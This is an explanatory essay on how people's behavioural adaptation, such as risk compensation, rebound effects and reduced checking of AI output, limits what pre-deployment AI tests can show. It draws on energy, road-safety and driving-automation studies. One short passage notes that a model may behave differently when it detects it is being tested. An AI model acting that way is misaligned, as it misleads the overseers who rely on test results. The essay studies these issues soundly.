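# Second-Order Behavioral Adaptation as a Limit on Evaluating AI Systems Before Deployment

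## What tests before deployment measure and what adaptation changes

Developers test AI systems before releasing them, and people rely on the results when deciding whether to release, buy or permit a system. These tests measure how the system performs while everyone around it behaves much as they do now. Once the system is widely used, people may check its work less, give it more to do, or change their own plans in response to it. Behavioral adaptation is any change in what people, firms or other systems do because the AI system is in use. It can shrink, cancel, reverse or enlarge the effect that the test measured.

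Suppose an office writes 100 documents a month with four errors in each, or 400 errors in total. In a trial, an AI assistant cuts the rate to two errors per document, so the office expects 200 errors a month. But the assistant also makes documents much easier to write, so the staff write 300 a month, with 600 errors in total. Total errors have risen by half, even though the trial's figure of two per document was right.

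The trial in this example is a pre-deployment test, which is any measurement of an AI system before general use. These tests range from benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with known answers) to trials with users. Errors per document is a per-use result. The month's total is a system-level outcome, which sums results across everyone the system affects, including people who never use it. The assistant's first-order effect is the change it causes if everyone's behavior stays the same, here 200 fewer errors. The second-order effect is the change that behavioral adaptation adds, here 400 more errors.

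In symbols, the total is

T = r × n

where r is the rate per use and n is the number of uses. A pre-deployment test estimates r. Both terms can change after release. In the example only n moved, but r could have moved too, if the staff had come to trust the assistant and stopped proofreading, or if the extra documents were of a kind it handles badly. Because the terms multiply, a 10 percent rise in either has the same effect on the total.

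Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, show that a low error rate can still produce a large number of errors. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the startup Oumi examined 4,326 searches for the New York Times and found 85 percent of summaries correct with the Gemini 2 model and 91 percent with Gemini 3. The error rate fell from 15 to 9 percent, a cut of 40 percent, so the number of summaries would have to grow by two thirds to bring the total number of errors back to its earlier level. Even at the lower rate, there are still millions of wrong answers an hour. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, starts from over 5 trillion searches a year and estimates roughly 225 billion false or misleading summaries. (Nine percent of 5 trillion is 450 billion, so the estimate seems to assume a summary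 on about half of all searches.) Neither figure is evidence of adaptation, since neither compares what people did before and after. The Decoder also points out that the study leaves open the system-level question of whether users end up with more correct information than they would have had without the summaries.

### The offset share

Energy economists have long had a measure for the gap between a forecast benefit and the benefit that arrives. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2014), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, illustrate it with an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A more efficient model should save 10 of them. If consumers and markets respond in ways that add 1 back, the responses have taken 10 percent of the forecast saving. The same ratio works for any benefit that a test predicts:

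offset share = 1 − (realized benefit ÷ benefit expected with behavior unchanged)

Suppose a test implies a 20 percent reduction in some harm, but the reduction in practice is 12 percent. The offset share is 1 − 12/20, or 40 percent. The table keeps the 20 percent forecast and varies the actual outcome. Its second column gives the change in use that would produce each outcome if the rate of harm per use stayed as tested.

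| Realized change in total harm | Change in number of uses | Offset share | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent reduction | 6 percent fewer | −0.25 | amplification |
| 20 percent reduction | none | 0 | no offset |
| 12 percent reduction | 10 percent more | 0.4 | partial offset |
| no change | 25 percent more | 1 | full offset |
| 5 percent increase | 31 percent more | 1.25 | backfire |

The office with the AI assistant has an offset share of 2, since it expected 200 fewer errors and got 200 more.

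A relatively small increase in use can cancel a modest improvement. Let e be the expected reduction as a fraction, and let m be the factor by which adaptation multiplies the total that the test implied. The offset share is then (1 − e)(m − 1)/e. When e is 0.2, a 25 percent increase in use cancels the whole benefit. When e is 0.9, use would have to grow tenfold to do the same. The offset share becomes unstable as e approaches zero and is undefined when the test finds no benefit, so it is useful mainly for systems that promise a definite improvement.

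A system with a high offset share can still do more good than harm. The office has more errors, but it also has three times as many documents, and people presumably wanted the extra ones. Gillingham and colleagues make the same point about energy. People who use more of a cheaper service gain from it, and society loses on balance only where the external costs of the extra use exceed those gains. For AI, external costs are often the reason for testing, so evaluators need to check case by case whether they exceed the gains.

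### Three things that resemble adaptation

A system can perform worse than expected after release for reasons unrelated to how anyone responds to it. The most familiar reason is ordinary distribution shift, where the cases in use differ from those in the test and would have differed even without the release. For example, a new tax law changes the documents an office writes whether or not the office uses an AI assistant. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, state the difference formally. Researchers commonly model a task as a Markov decision process, in which P(s′|s,a) is the probability that state s′ follows when the system takes action a in state s. That probability does not depend on the system's policy, which is its general rule for choosing actions. After deployment, other people and programs observe the policy and adjust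 to it, so P comes to depend on the policy. They call this endogenous non-stationarity, and the practical test for it is whether the change would have occurred without the release.

New Jersey adopted algorithmic risk assessment for defendants in 2017, and pretrial detention there has since fallen by 67 percent. But Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that the effect of such tools is hard to isolate because they often arrive together with wider reforms. They also describe a widely used hospital model for detecting sepsis. In outside validation, it missed 67 percent of the patients who had sepsis and raised alerts on 18 percent of all hospitalized patients. The missed patients are a poor per-use result, which doesn't depend on anyone changing their behavior. A second kind of failure, due to adaptation, would occur if clinicians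 grew tired of the alerts and started ignoring them.

A model may also behave differently in a test because it detects the test. The measured rate is then wrong from the start, because of the model and not because the people around it changed. A tester could in principle fix this by making the test indistinguishable from real use. This would not help the office, where the assistant made two errors per document both during and after the trial.

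Measurement error can also distort estimates of how people's behavior changes. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026) reports that one AI detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of the same set of court complaints as AI-written, depending on its settings. Using calibrated detectors, the researchers found signs of AI-assisted drafting rising from near zero in 2022 to more than a third of the complaints they examined from Santa Clara in 2026. An uncalibrated detector could have made this real change in behavior look trivial or total. The AI Overviews figures have a similar weakness, because the benchmark behind them consists of questions that at least one AI model had already failed. Multiplying an error rate (r) from these hard questions by the number of everyday searches (n) combines figures from different uses.

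The UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC) observes that realized energy savings generally fall short of engineering estimates, and it offers behavioral response as one explanation. The estimates may also have been too high, so a shortfall alone does not prove adaptation.

### The argument in five steps

The case for treating adaptation as a limit on testing runs as follows.

1. Pre-deployment tests hold the behavior surrounding a system fixed.
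2. Deployment changes that behavior.
3. The change is large enough to matter.
4. The change does not show at small scale or over short periods.
5. Therefore tests and early stages of a rollout cannot by themselves establish system-level outcomes.

Premises 3 and 4 are the disputed ones. The first three premises imply that a test that holds behavior fixed can mislead about totals. Premise 4 extends this conclusion to staged rollouts, in which a developer releases a system to a few users first. If premise 4 is false, a careful rollout would catch what the tests missed.

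Premise 1 is nearly true by construction for benchmarks because, as Trivedi and colleagues note, a benchmark does not respond when the system improves. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and the environment, similarly argues that evaluations of AI's efficiency gains are too narrow to include behavioral, economic and institutional responses. For trials with users, the premise holds only in part. Participants may adapt during the trial, for example by no longer checking the assistant's work in the second week, but their competitors, customers and regulators mostly do not. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a testing method, FRAME, that includes more of the adaptation by following panelists through repeated interactions to see how effects accumulate.

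On premise 2, Trivedi and colleagues describe adaptation by individuals, institutions and other algorithms. Students reorganize their studying around an AI tutor. Once algorithms screen job applications, candidates rewrite their résumés and recruiters shift their criteria. Pricing programs learn by competing with one another and arrive at higher prices, though nobody designed them to. There are exceptions, such as a large pilot recounted by Liu and colleagues, in which randomly chosen caseworkers were given a tool for recommending job programs and largely ignored it. Still, few people would deny that systems in wide use change how some people behave.

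Trivedi and colleagues concede that adaptations to weakly capable systems may be small and the gap between test and deployment tolerable. They expect the gap to widen with capability, because a system that exploits existing patterns more thoroughly gives others a stronger reason to change them. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't estimate the size of the gap. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) considers a different objection, that AI's effects on users' thinking are modest and will fade as users adapt, just as people learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. The paper's best reply is that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an AI agent takes actions in a running plan that the user must follow closely enough to authorize. This reply is persuasive for agents but much less so for a chatbot that answers questions. The paper also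 cites reports of declining attention, but these are largely self-reported.

Evidence from energy use gives some sense of scale, though it concerns a different technology. Gillingham and colleagues think rebound, the extra use that follows when efficiency makes a service cheaper, clearly exists, but they find little support for backfire, in which the extra use exceeds the savings. Premise 3 does not require backfire. If a regulator approves a system on condition that it cuts some harm by at least 15 percent, and the test shows a cut of 20 percent, an offset share of 0.4 reduces the cut to 12 percent and makes the approval a mistake. If the test shows a cut of 80 percent, the same offset share leaves a cut of 48 percent and the approval stands. The premise can therefore be true for one decision and false for another about the same system.

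The plausibility of premise 4 depends on the kind of adaptation. *The Jevons paradox unravelled* (Lange, Kern and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a short run, in which prices, quantities and incomes change, from a long run, in which preferences, technologies and capital stock change too. It cites a series of modeling studies of a 5 percent gain in energy efficiency, in which the economy-wide rebound ranges from 30 percent to over 100 percent depending on the time horizon. Although these results come from models rather than observations, they show how a study covering a short period could report a partial offset where a longer one would report backfire. Other responses are fast and don't require many users. A user who stops proofreading after three good drafts will do so in a trial of twenty people, and the trial will detect this if it records proofreading. The premise is most plausible for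 responses that work through markets, institutions or shared norms.

### How evaluation researchers draw the line

Evaluation researchers have drawn similar boundaries, but they sort effects more by where or when they appear than by what causes them. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) proposed three layers of evaluation in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. For misinformation, the capability layer covers whether a model produces false statements, the human interaction layer covers whether people who see those statements believe them, and the systemic impact layer covers the effects on public knowledge and trust in media. They noted that some effects may emerge only at large scale, and that a harm too small to detect in one interaction can become visible across a society. They surveyed the safety evaluations that existed in October 2023 and found that most covered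 the capability layer.

Later work classified effects by order instead of layer. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) defines first-order effects as immediate outputs and second-order effects as any long-term consequences of use. This second category is broader than one based on adaptation, because a wrong dosage that injures a patient months later would count as second-order even if nobody had changed their behavior.

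*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027), a framework for a 2026 conference, matches primary, secondary and tertiary effects to methods for studying them. Benchmarks capture primary effects, which are the outputs of a model in isolation. Secondary effects are changes in workflows, job roles and team decision-making. Usability studies begin to reveal these, and field tests show more. Tertiary effects, such as changes in productivity or profit, build up over longer periods and require longitudinal studies combined with incident tracking. In the framework's worked example, a hypothetical classroom chatbot, evaluators address a concern about over-reliance by counting how often teachers review the quizzes the chatbot writes, which is a direct measure of behavioral adaptation. Schwartz and colleagues also suggest recruiting people who do not use AI and giving their responses extra weight,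 because the effects can reach them too.

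## Risk compensation: how people respond to added protection

Risk compensation means taking more risk because one is, or feels, better protected. Economists and road safety researchers have argued since the 1970s about whether safer cars lead people to drive more dangerously. Economists often call this the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, whose 1975 article *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* set off much of the argument. A crash test, like a benchmark, measures a protection while people's behavior stays fixed. Roads are useful for studying how people respond to protection because governments have counted road deaths for decades, including deaths among people outside the protected cars.

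### How protection makes risk cheaper

Driving fast, following closely and talking on the phone at the wheel usually give a driver more time or enjoyment, but they also raise the chance of injury. Peltzman grouped such choices under the name "driving intensity". A device that makes them less dangerous gives a driver who values speed a reason to drive faster. Drivers can also respond to less protection by taking more care. The economist David Henderson recalls at Econlib a family trip at 65 to 70 miles an hour on which his daughter, then about seven, asked to unbuckle her belt to reach a book. Henderson agreed, slowed to 55 and watched the road more closely.

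A textbook chapter, LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, turns the idea into a small model. Let x be the chance of an accident, from 0 to 1, and let S be the quality of the car's safety features. The driver can have intensity equal to S × x, so a safer car gives more intensity for the same risk. In the simplest version, the driver's satisfaction is

U = (1 − x) × (S × x)

which rises with intensity and falls with risk. When S is 1, the driver does best at x = 0.5. (The risks are unrealistically high to make the graphs readable.) Now double S. An engineer who assumes unchanged driving keeps intensity at 0.5 and predicts that the risk will fall to 0.25. But S only multiplies the whole expression, so the best x is still 0.5. The driver doubles the intensity, and the risk stays exactly where it was.

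The offset is complete here because of the formula chosen for the driver's satisfaction. In a safer car, driving more intensely gives up less safety, which encourages the driver to take more risk. The safer car also leaves the driver better off, and the driver may take part of that gain as extra safety. These two effects cancel in this formula, but with other preferences either could be larger. Theory therefore predicts that drivers will respond but doesn't determine by how much, as LibreTexts acknowledges.

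Some of the danger can also move to other people. A seat belt reduces occupant deaths per crash, but riskier driving adds crashes. The belt doesn't protect pedestrians and cyclists, so the extra crashes only put them in more danger. Suppose a country has 35,000 deaths a year inside cars and 5,000 outside them, roughly the US figures for the 1980s and 1990s. A new device halves occupant deaths per crash, and drivers respond by having 20 percent more crashes of every kind. Deaths inside cars fall to 21,000 and deaths outside rise to 6,000. The total is 27,000, when it would have been 22,500 if driving hadn't changed. That is an offset share of 26 percent. Crashes would have to rise by 78 percent to bring total deaths back to 40,000.

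### Peltzman's projection and its critics

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required several safety features in cars. According to the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), they included seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, windshields that resist penetration, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that annual deaths would have been 20 percent higher without these features, which is equivalent to the features reducing deaths by about 17 percent. Peltzman objected that these studies ignored how drivers would respond.

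To measure the response, Peltzman estimated how many people would have died without the rules. He fitted equations relating the death rate over time to economic and other conditions, used them to project the rate without regulation, and compared the projection with the actual rate. The two were about the same. He also separated deaths inside cars from deaths outside them. The data over time suggested that regulation had saved some occupants but had led to more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents, as one would expect if drivers had responded to the added protection by driving more aggressively. Cross-section data, which compare different places in the same period, did not show this pattern.

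The offsets that Peltzman called "virtually complete" included both the response of drivers and the safety that some buyers would have chosen without any law. Only the first is risk compensation, so he was not claiming that drivers took back the whole benefit. The second means that the rules added less protection than the engineers supposed. A longer version published the same year, Peltzman's *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), describes the evidence more cautiously, as broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking by drivers.

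Peltzman's conclusion depends on the projected death rate. If that projection was too low by a sixth, the devices worked as well as the engineers had said and drivers did not respond at all. In an exchange published as Joksch and Peltzman's *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (1976), H. C. Joksch rebuilt Peltzman's time-series equations and found them unstable, and therefore useless for prediction. Some of the variables were arbitrary choices, some were correlated with one another, and important factors were missing. Correlated variables are a particular problem for a projection because a regression cannot easily separate their effects on a past trend, and the forecasts diverge once the variables stop moving together. Joksch also found that Peltzman's conclusions about young drivers did not match their actual accident involvement.

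Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected to how Peltzman combined different kinds of death. Peltzman counted motorcyclists among the deaths outside cars, and motorcyclist deaths can rise because more people ride. After Robertson adjusted the model for the involvement of cars and motorcycles and removed proxy measures he considered distorting, it indicated that regulation had reduced deaths. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model with richer data and found little or no offsetting behavior.

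Peltzman has since conceded much of this. In an interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he calls the study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He maintains that his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the response. He also describes the result there as more but milder accidents, with the number of driver deaths unchanged, whereas in the 1975 version driver and passenger deaths fell and pedestrian deaths rose. The difference matters because it determines whether the harm from riskier driving falls on the drivers themselves or on other people.

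### Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis

A randomized comparison can measure risk compensation without a projection. *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, by Aschenbrenner and Biehl, tested whether drivers would cancel the safety advantages of anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking under hard braking so that the driver can still steer. The brakes had shown clear safety advantages in tests but were not yet widespread. Munich taxi drivers received cars with or without them at random. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and data on acceleration, behavior and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. The two groups crashed at about the same rate. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways in which drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

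Random assignment meant that reckless drivers could not choose the better brakes. It also allowed a sample of taxis in one city to reveal a response that tests of the brakes had missed. Each driver could adapt without waiting for others, and the study lasted long enough for them to learn what the brakes could do. The Fraser Institute cites later studies in which drivers with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front more closely.

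Risk compensation is probably not the whole explanation for the disappointing record of anti-lock brakes. TRL, a British transport research organization, found more accidents among older men and among women driving cars with these brakes, even when they knew how the system worked. One explanation it considered was that younger men may be better able to exert the physical effort the brakes require. The brakes can also increase harm to other people without anyone becoming more careless. In crash records from five US states, cars with anti-lock brakes were about 32 percent less likely to run into the car ahead on wet roads, but about 30 percent more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops sooner leaves less room for the driver behind it.

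### Seat belt laws

New York passed the first US seat belt law in 1984, and every other state except New Hampshire followed over the next eleven years. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), Cohen and Einav used this uneven timing to estimate how much the laws raised belt use, and then how much belt use changed deaths inside and outside cars. Their data covered the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Belt use rose by about 22 percentage points under laws that let police stop a driver merely for not wearing a belt (primary enforcement), and by about 11 points under laws that allowed a fine only after a stop for something else (secondary enforcement).

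The effect of belt use on deaths is harder to measure because people buckle up more where and when driving is dangerous, so a simple regression makes belts look harmful. In Cohen and Einav's data, a 1 percent increase in belt use went with 0.16 percent more deaths among people outside cars, as the compensation theory predicts. When they compared each state with itself over time, the sign reversed. When they also used only the variation in belt use that the laws had caused, the figure was a 0.04 percent decrease, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Deaths inside cars fell by 0.13 percent for each 1 percent increase in use. Cohen and Einav concluded that earlier studies had found compensation largely because those studies had not corrected for the reasons people wear belts.

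The estimate for people outside cars is indistinguishable from zero, but its standard error is 0.121, so the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.28 to +0.20. At the top of that range, a 10 percent increase in belt use would lead to about 100 more deaths a year outside cars and save about 455 people inside them. The data therefore allow for some compensation, but far too little to cancel the benefit.

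Cohen and Einav's estimates also show how a smaller benefit than predicted can be mistaken for risk compensation. They calculated that raising national seat belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, whereas the federal government estimated 5,536. They attribute the gap to the government's estimate of how well belts work, which relied on belt use among drivers in fatal crashes instead of drivers observed on the road. Someone who took the federal figure as the expected benefit could conclude instead that compensation had offset 46 to 73 percent of it.

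One of their results did suggest compensation. When they related deaths directly to the laws, primary enforcement was associated with about 9 percent more deaths outside cars, which they could not explain. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, replicated the study and extended the data to 2019, and this association was no longer statistically significant. They found that primary laws reduced deaths inside cars by 5 to 9 percent, with little sign of harm to others. But when they gave more populous states more weight, switching from secondary to primary enforcement was associated with more deaths outside cars in three of four versions of the analysis.

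In Anderson and colleagues' main estimates by year, primary seat belt laws reduced deaths inside cars by about 5 percent in the year they took effect and by nearly 9 percent four or more years later. If drivers had gradually offset the benefit by taking more risks, the reduction should have shrunk over time.

Observations of actual driving are generally consistent with this, but they do not all agree. After Newfoundland introduced a seat belt law, belt use there rose from 16 to 77 percent, while it hardly changed in Nova Scotia, which had no law at the time. Observers in both provinces recorded speed, following distance, left turns across traffic and behavior at amber lights. Drivers in the two provinces changed in similar ways, except that those in Newfoundland slowed down on expressways. However, a 1994 study of habitual belt wearers and non-wearers concluded that they drove faster and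 less carefully when belted.

### Why racing drivers respond more

NASCAR, the main American stock car racing series, offers much better data than ordinary roads. In *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (Insurance Journal, 2007), Russell Sobel said that racing let him compare the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather as their cars became safer. The safety equipment is compulsory, so drivers do not choose their level of protection. *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) analyzed races from 1972 to 1993. Safer cars led to more accidents and more caution periods, when officials slow the race after an incident. Drivers were still less likely to be injured, so the change in their driving offset only part of the safety benefit.

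Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied the introduction of a compulsory head-and-neck restraint in motor racing. Serious driver injuries almost disappeared, but accidents per race increased. The risk also rose for spectators and pit crews, whom the restraint does not protect. Peltzman suspected that danger was transferred to pedestrians in the same way, but researchers can observe the transfer much more clearly in racing.

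A later study by Andrew Maness covers 662 races from 1994 to 2013. It found that a 10 percent improvement in driver safety increased recklessness by up to 3.8 percent, according to the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014). If this means 10 percent less injury per wreck and 3.8 percent more wrecks, injuries fall by 6.6 percent instead of 10, so the added recklessness offsets about a third of the benefit. Formula One drivers seem to have offset more of it. According to *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

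Racing drivers have unusually strong reasons to respond to added protection by taking more risks. An aggressive pass can win a place and prize money, while a commuter who overtakes on the way to work may save a minute. Rivals face the same temptation, so a driver who stays cautious after everyone's car becomes safer will probably lose ground. Racing drivers also know their equipment well and have no speed limits between caution periods. Commuters who expect to walk away from a crash still have reason to avoid one, because a seat belt does nothing to reduce repair bills, fines or higher insurance premiums.

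Differences in measurement may explain part of the contrast. Race officials see every crash, whereas researchers studying seat belts rely mostly on deaths outside cars, which are few in any one state and vary considerably from year to year. A small increase in careless driving would therefore be easier to detect at a racetrack than on the road. Still, deaths inside cars stay lower after belt laws, so it is unlikely that ordinary drivers become much more careless without researchers noticing.

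### Some compensation, full compensation and useless protection

The literature supports the claim that people compensate to some degree for added protection, but not that they compensate completely or that safety measures are therefore useless. Discussions of the Peltzman effect often fail to separate these claims. The racing studies are the best evidence that compensation occurs, and the study of Munich taxi drivers adds evidence from ordinary traffic. The seat belt studies show that the effect can be too small to detect.

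The best-known theory of complete compensation is risk homeostasis, which the psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed in 1982. Wilde argued that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behavior to return to it, much as a thermostat returns a room to a set temperature. The offset share would then be 1 in the long run for any measure that didn't change the target. The Munich taxis and the early Formula One results fit this prediction. Wilde also pointed to Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Road deaths dropped, then returned to their earlier trend within about two years as people got used to the change. This shows only that people take more care while a situation feels dangerous, not that they compensate completely, because deaths would follow a similar pattern if drivers compensated for half of every change in risk.

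Seat belt laws are strong evidence against Wilde's theory as a general rule. Deaths inside cars fell and stayed down for years, and NASCAR drivers became less likely to be injured even as they crashed more. A defender could reply that the laws also changed people's target level of risk, but that would make the theory nearly impossible to refute unless its supporters say beforehand which measures change the target. Aschenbrenner and Biehl did this for anti-lock brakes, which they classed as leaving the target unchanged. Their study was therefore a fair test, and its results supported the theory, but one success with one device is not enough to support a claim about all protection.

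Peltzman rejects the idea that seat belts are useless and says that people who thought he opposed them misunderstood his work. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, estimates that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives from 1960 through 2012. It used published effectiveness estimates to calculate how many people would have died without the equipment. This is close to the engineering method that Peltzman criticized, so the estimate does not settle whether the equipment saved lives once changes in driving are included. The seat belt studies are better evidence of a benefit because their death counts already reflect any change in how people drove.

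Even if drivers compensated completely for a safety device, it would still have value because they value the time they save, just as the office with the AI assistant valued its extra documents. Henderson raised this point at the workshop where Peltzman first presented his results, but Peltzman was asking only whether the rules had reduced deaths. The point is weakest where the danger shifts to pedestrians, because they get none of the saved time.

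### When compensation is large

These results suggest that compensation is larger when people notice the protection, gain something from taking more risk, are free to change their behavior, and have room to take more risk than they already do. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) compared the two devices among taxi drivers because little was known about which features of a safety measure lead people to adapt.

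The table applies the conditions to four protections. The entries for gain and freedom are judgments about typical drivers, and the response to the stronger frame is a prediction.

| Protection | Noticed in use | Gain from more risk | Freedom and room to take it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger frame, ordinary driver | no | usually small | restricted by traffic and law | little expected |
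| Seat belt, ordinary driver | yes | usually small | restricted by traffic and law | little or none found |
| Anti-lock brakes, taxi driver | yes, when braking hard | more fares per shift | restricted by traffic and law | no fewer crashes |
| Neck restraint, racing driver | yes | places and prize money | wide | more crashes, far fewer serious injuries |

A stronger car frame and anti-lock brakes differ most in whether the driver notices them. The frame matters only in a crash, which most drivers rarely experience. Drivers who don't know that the frame is stronger have no reason to speed up, so nearly all of the benefit should remain. Anti-lock brakes change how the car behaves whenever the driver brakes hard on a slippery road. The driver learns that the car stays controllable and may start to rely on this. The brakes are also meant to prevent crashes, which would save the driver repair bills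 as well as injuries, whereas a stronger frame only reduces injuries.

This comparison also counts against Peltzman's original result. Energy-absorbing steering columns and padded instrument panels are closer to the hidden frame than to anti-lock brakes. Drivers could have compensated for them only if they knew, in a general way, that new cars were safer. It seems unlikely that such vague knowledge produced an almost complete offset when the much more obvious seat belt produced so little.

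Noticing a protection does not by itself lead people to take more risk. Drivers know when they are wearing a seat belt, but most have little to gain from extra risk and limited opportunity to take it. To see the effect of limited opportunity in the LibreTexts model, suppose traffic caps driving intensity at 0.75. When S doubles, the driver would like to raise intensity from 0.5 to 1 but can only reach 0.75, so the accident risk falls from 0.5 to 0.375. The engineer had predicted 0.25, so the offset share is one half instead of one, although the driver's preferences are the same. Similarly, someone who already drives as fast as the car will go cannot respond to better protection by speeding up.

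Whether a protection counts as hidden depends on who is deciding how much risk to take. A user who checks an AI system less carefully after seeing its accuracy score is responding to a visible protection, but that user cannot respond to an unannounced fix. The developer knows about the fix and may release a more capable system because of it. Hidden protections can also become visible later. If a carmaker begins advertising a stronger frame, drivers may start to rely on it, and a safety study that ended before the advertising would miss their response.

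## How users' checking and skills change when they rely on AI

Someone using an AI system can start to check its work less or give it harder and riskier tasks, just as a driver in a safer car can start to drive faster. Over time, people who rely on the system may also lose the skill to work without it. A test in which participants spend one afternoon on assigned tasks will miss most of this, because they have little time to build up trust or get out of practice and can't choose which tasks to give the system.

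Reduced checking and riskier delegation can both be forms of risk compensation. A lawyer who stops looking up an assistant's citations because they have nearly always been right accepts some risk to save time. So does a lawyer who starts using the assistant for court filings after using it only for internal memos. But people also check less without deciding to. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop looking closely at them. Telling people about the remaining risk might change either lawyer's decision, but it won't do much to reduce approval fatigue.

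Skill loss differs from risk compensation because a person can be out of practice while trying as hard as ever. Taking the AI away helps distinguish them, since someone who had only stopped checking can start again at once, while a lost skill takes practice to recover.

### The arithmetic of a human check

When a person reviews an AI system's work, the rate of harm per use depends on both of them:

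r = a × (1 − c)

Here a is the AI's error rate and c is the share of errors that the reviewer catches. If the AI errs 5 percent of the time and the reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors, 1 percent of outputs go out with an error. Suppose a new version errs only 2 percent of the time. If the reviewer still caught 80 percent of the errors, the rate would fall to 0.4 percent. But if the catch rate drops to 40 percent, 1.2 percent of outputs go out with an error, more than before the improvement. The offset share is then 1.33, a backfire. A drop to 50 percent would cancel the whole benefit.

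The better the reviewer was originally, the smaller the drop in checking needed to cancel the benefit of a more accurate AI. Suppose the AI's error rate falls from 5 percent to 2 percent. If the reviewer originally caught 95 percent of errors, the improvement disappears when the catch rate falls to 87.5 percent. If the reviewer caught only 20 percent, some improvement remains even if they stop checking, because 4 percent of outputs went out wrong before and 2 percent do now. In general, less checking cannot cancel the gain if the new AI makes fewer errors than used to get past the old AI's reviewer.

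As an AI improves, reviewers have a reason to check less carefully, because the same effort finds fewer errors. Suppose the AI's errors fall from 50 to 20 per 1,000 outputs. A careful reviewer who catches 80 percent of them would now find 16 instead of 40. If reviewers ease off and catch only 40 percent, they find 8. Because they know only about the errors they catch, they see an 80 percent fall in errors when the actual fall is 60 percent. That impression may encourage them to check even less.

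Delegating different tasks to an AI changes its average error rate (a) rather than the share of errors that reviewers catch (c). Suppose a new version errs on 2 percent of routine tasks and 10 percent of hard ones, but was tested only on routine tasks. If users come to trust it and hard tasks grow to 30 percent of what they delegate, its average error rate is 4.4 percent. A reviewer who still catches 80 percent of errors now misses errors in 0.88 percent of tasks, more than twice the 0.4 percent expected from the test. Whether this is a loss depends on how often people got the hard tasks wrong when they did them themselves.

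### Reliance on first use

Some reliance appears within a single session. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected significantly less when they expected AI support. In another, doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when an AI system was marking suspicious spots. A short test can find such effects if it records what the doctors do as well as the final result.

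Much of the evidence on language models also concerns how people rely on them at a given moment. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* reviews studies in which users took fluent writing or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers supervising coding agents assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. Experts seem especially likely to rely too much on AI when they work slightly outside their own field, as when a developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. Of these findings, this is the closest to riskier delegation, because the developer hands over the work they are least able to check.

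These studies show that people use poor shortcuts, but not that their checking got worse over time. The same review cites initial evidence that people who write essays with a language model have reduced brain connectivity. That may only mean they made less effort while the tool was helping them. To show skill loss, a study would need to test the same people without the tool, before and after a period of using it.

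### Drivers over the first weeks

Partial driving automation steers a car and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. This is the same job as the reviewer's in the arithmetic above, and cameras in the car can record how well the driver does it. For *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent Volvos with a system called Pilot Assist to 29 Boston-area drivers for four weeks each, between 2016 and 2019. They measured the percentage of time on highways and similar roads that drivers spent on distracting tasks such as using a phone, eating or grooming. The table gives the results for three groups of drivers, who took part at different times.

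| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1 | 16.8 | 5.7 | 18.8 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8 | 9.6 | 7.4 | 24.7 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2 | 18.7 | 31.8 | 33.7 |

A two-week study of groups A and B would have been misleading, because these drivers were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it during the first two weeks, but more distracted with it later. Group C was distracted from the start. Its drivers had newer software, drove more, and had received training that emphasized the system's benefits, so it's hard to say which of these made the difference.

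The later figures for groups A and B come from very little driving, about an hour with Pilot Assist for group A and 36 minutes for group B. The increase was statistically significant in group B but not in group A. Group C's figures are much more reliable because they come from about 26 hours of driving, but they show a high level of distraction rather than an increase.

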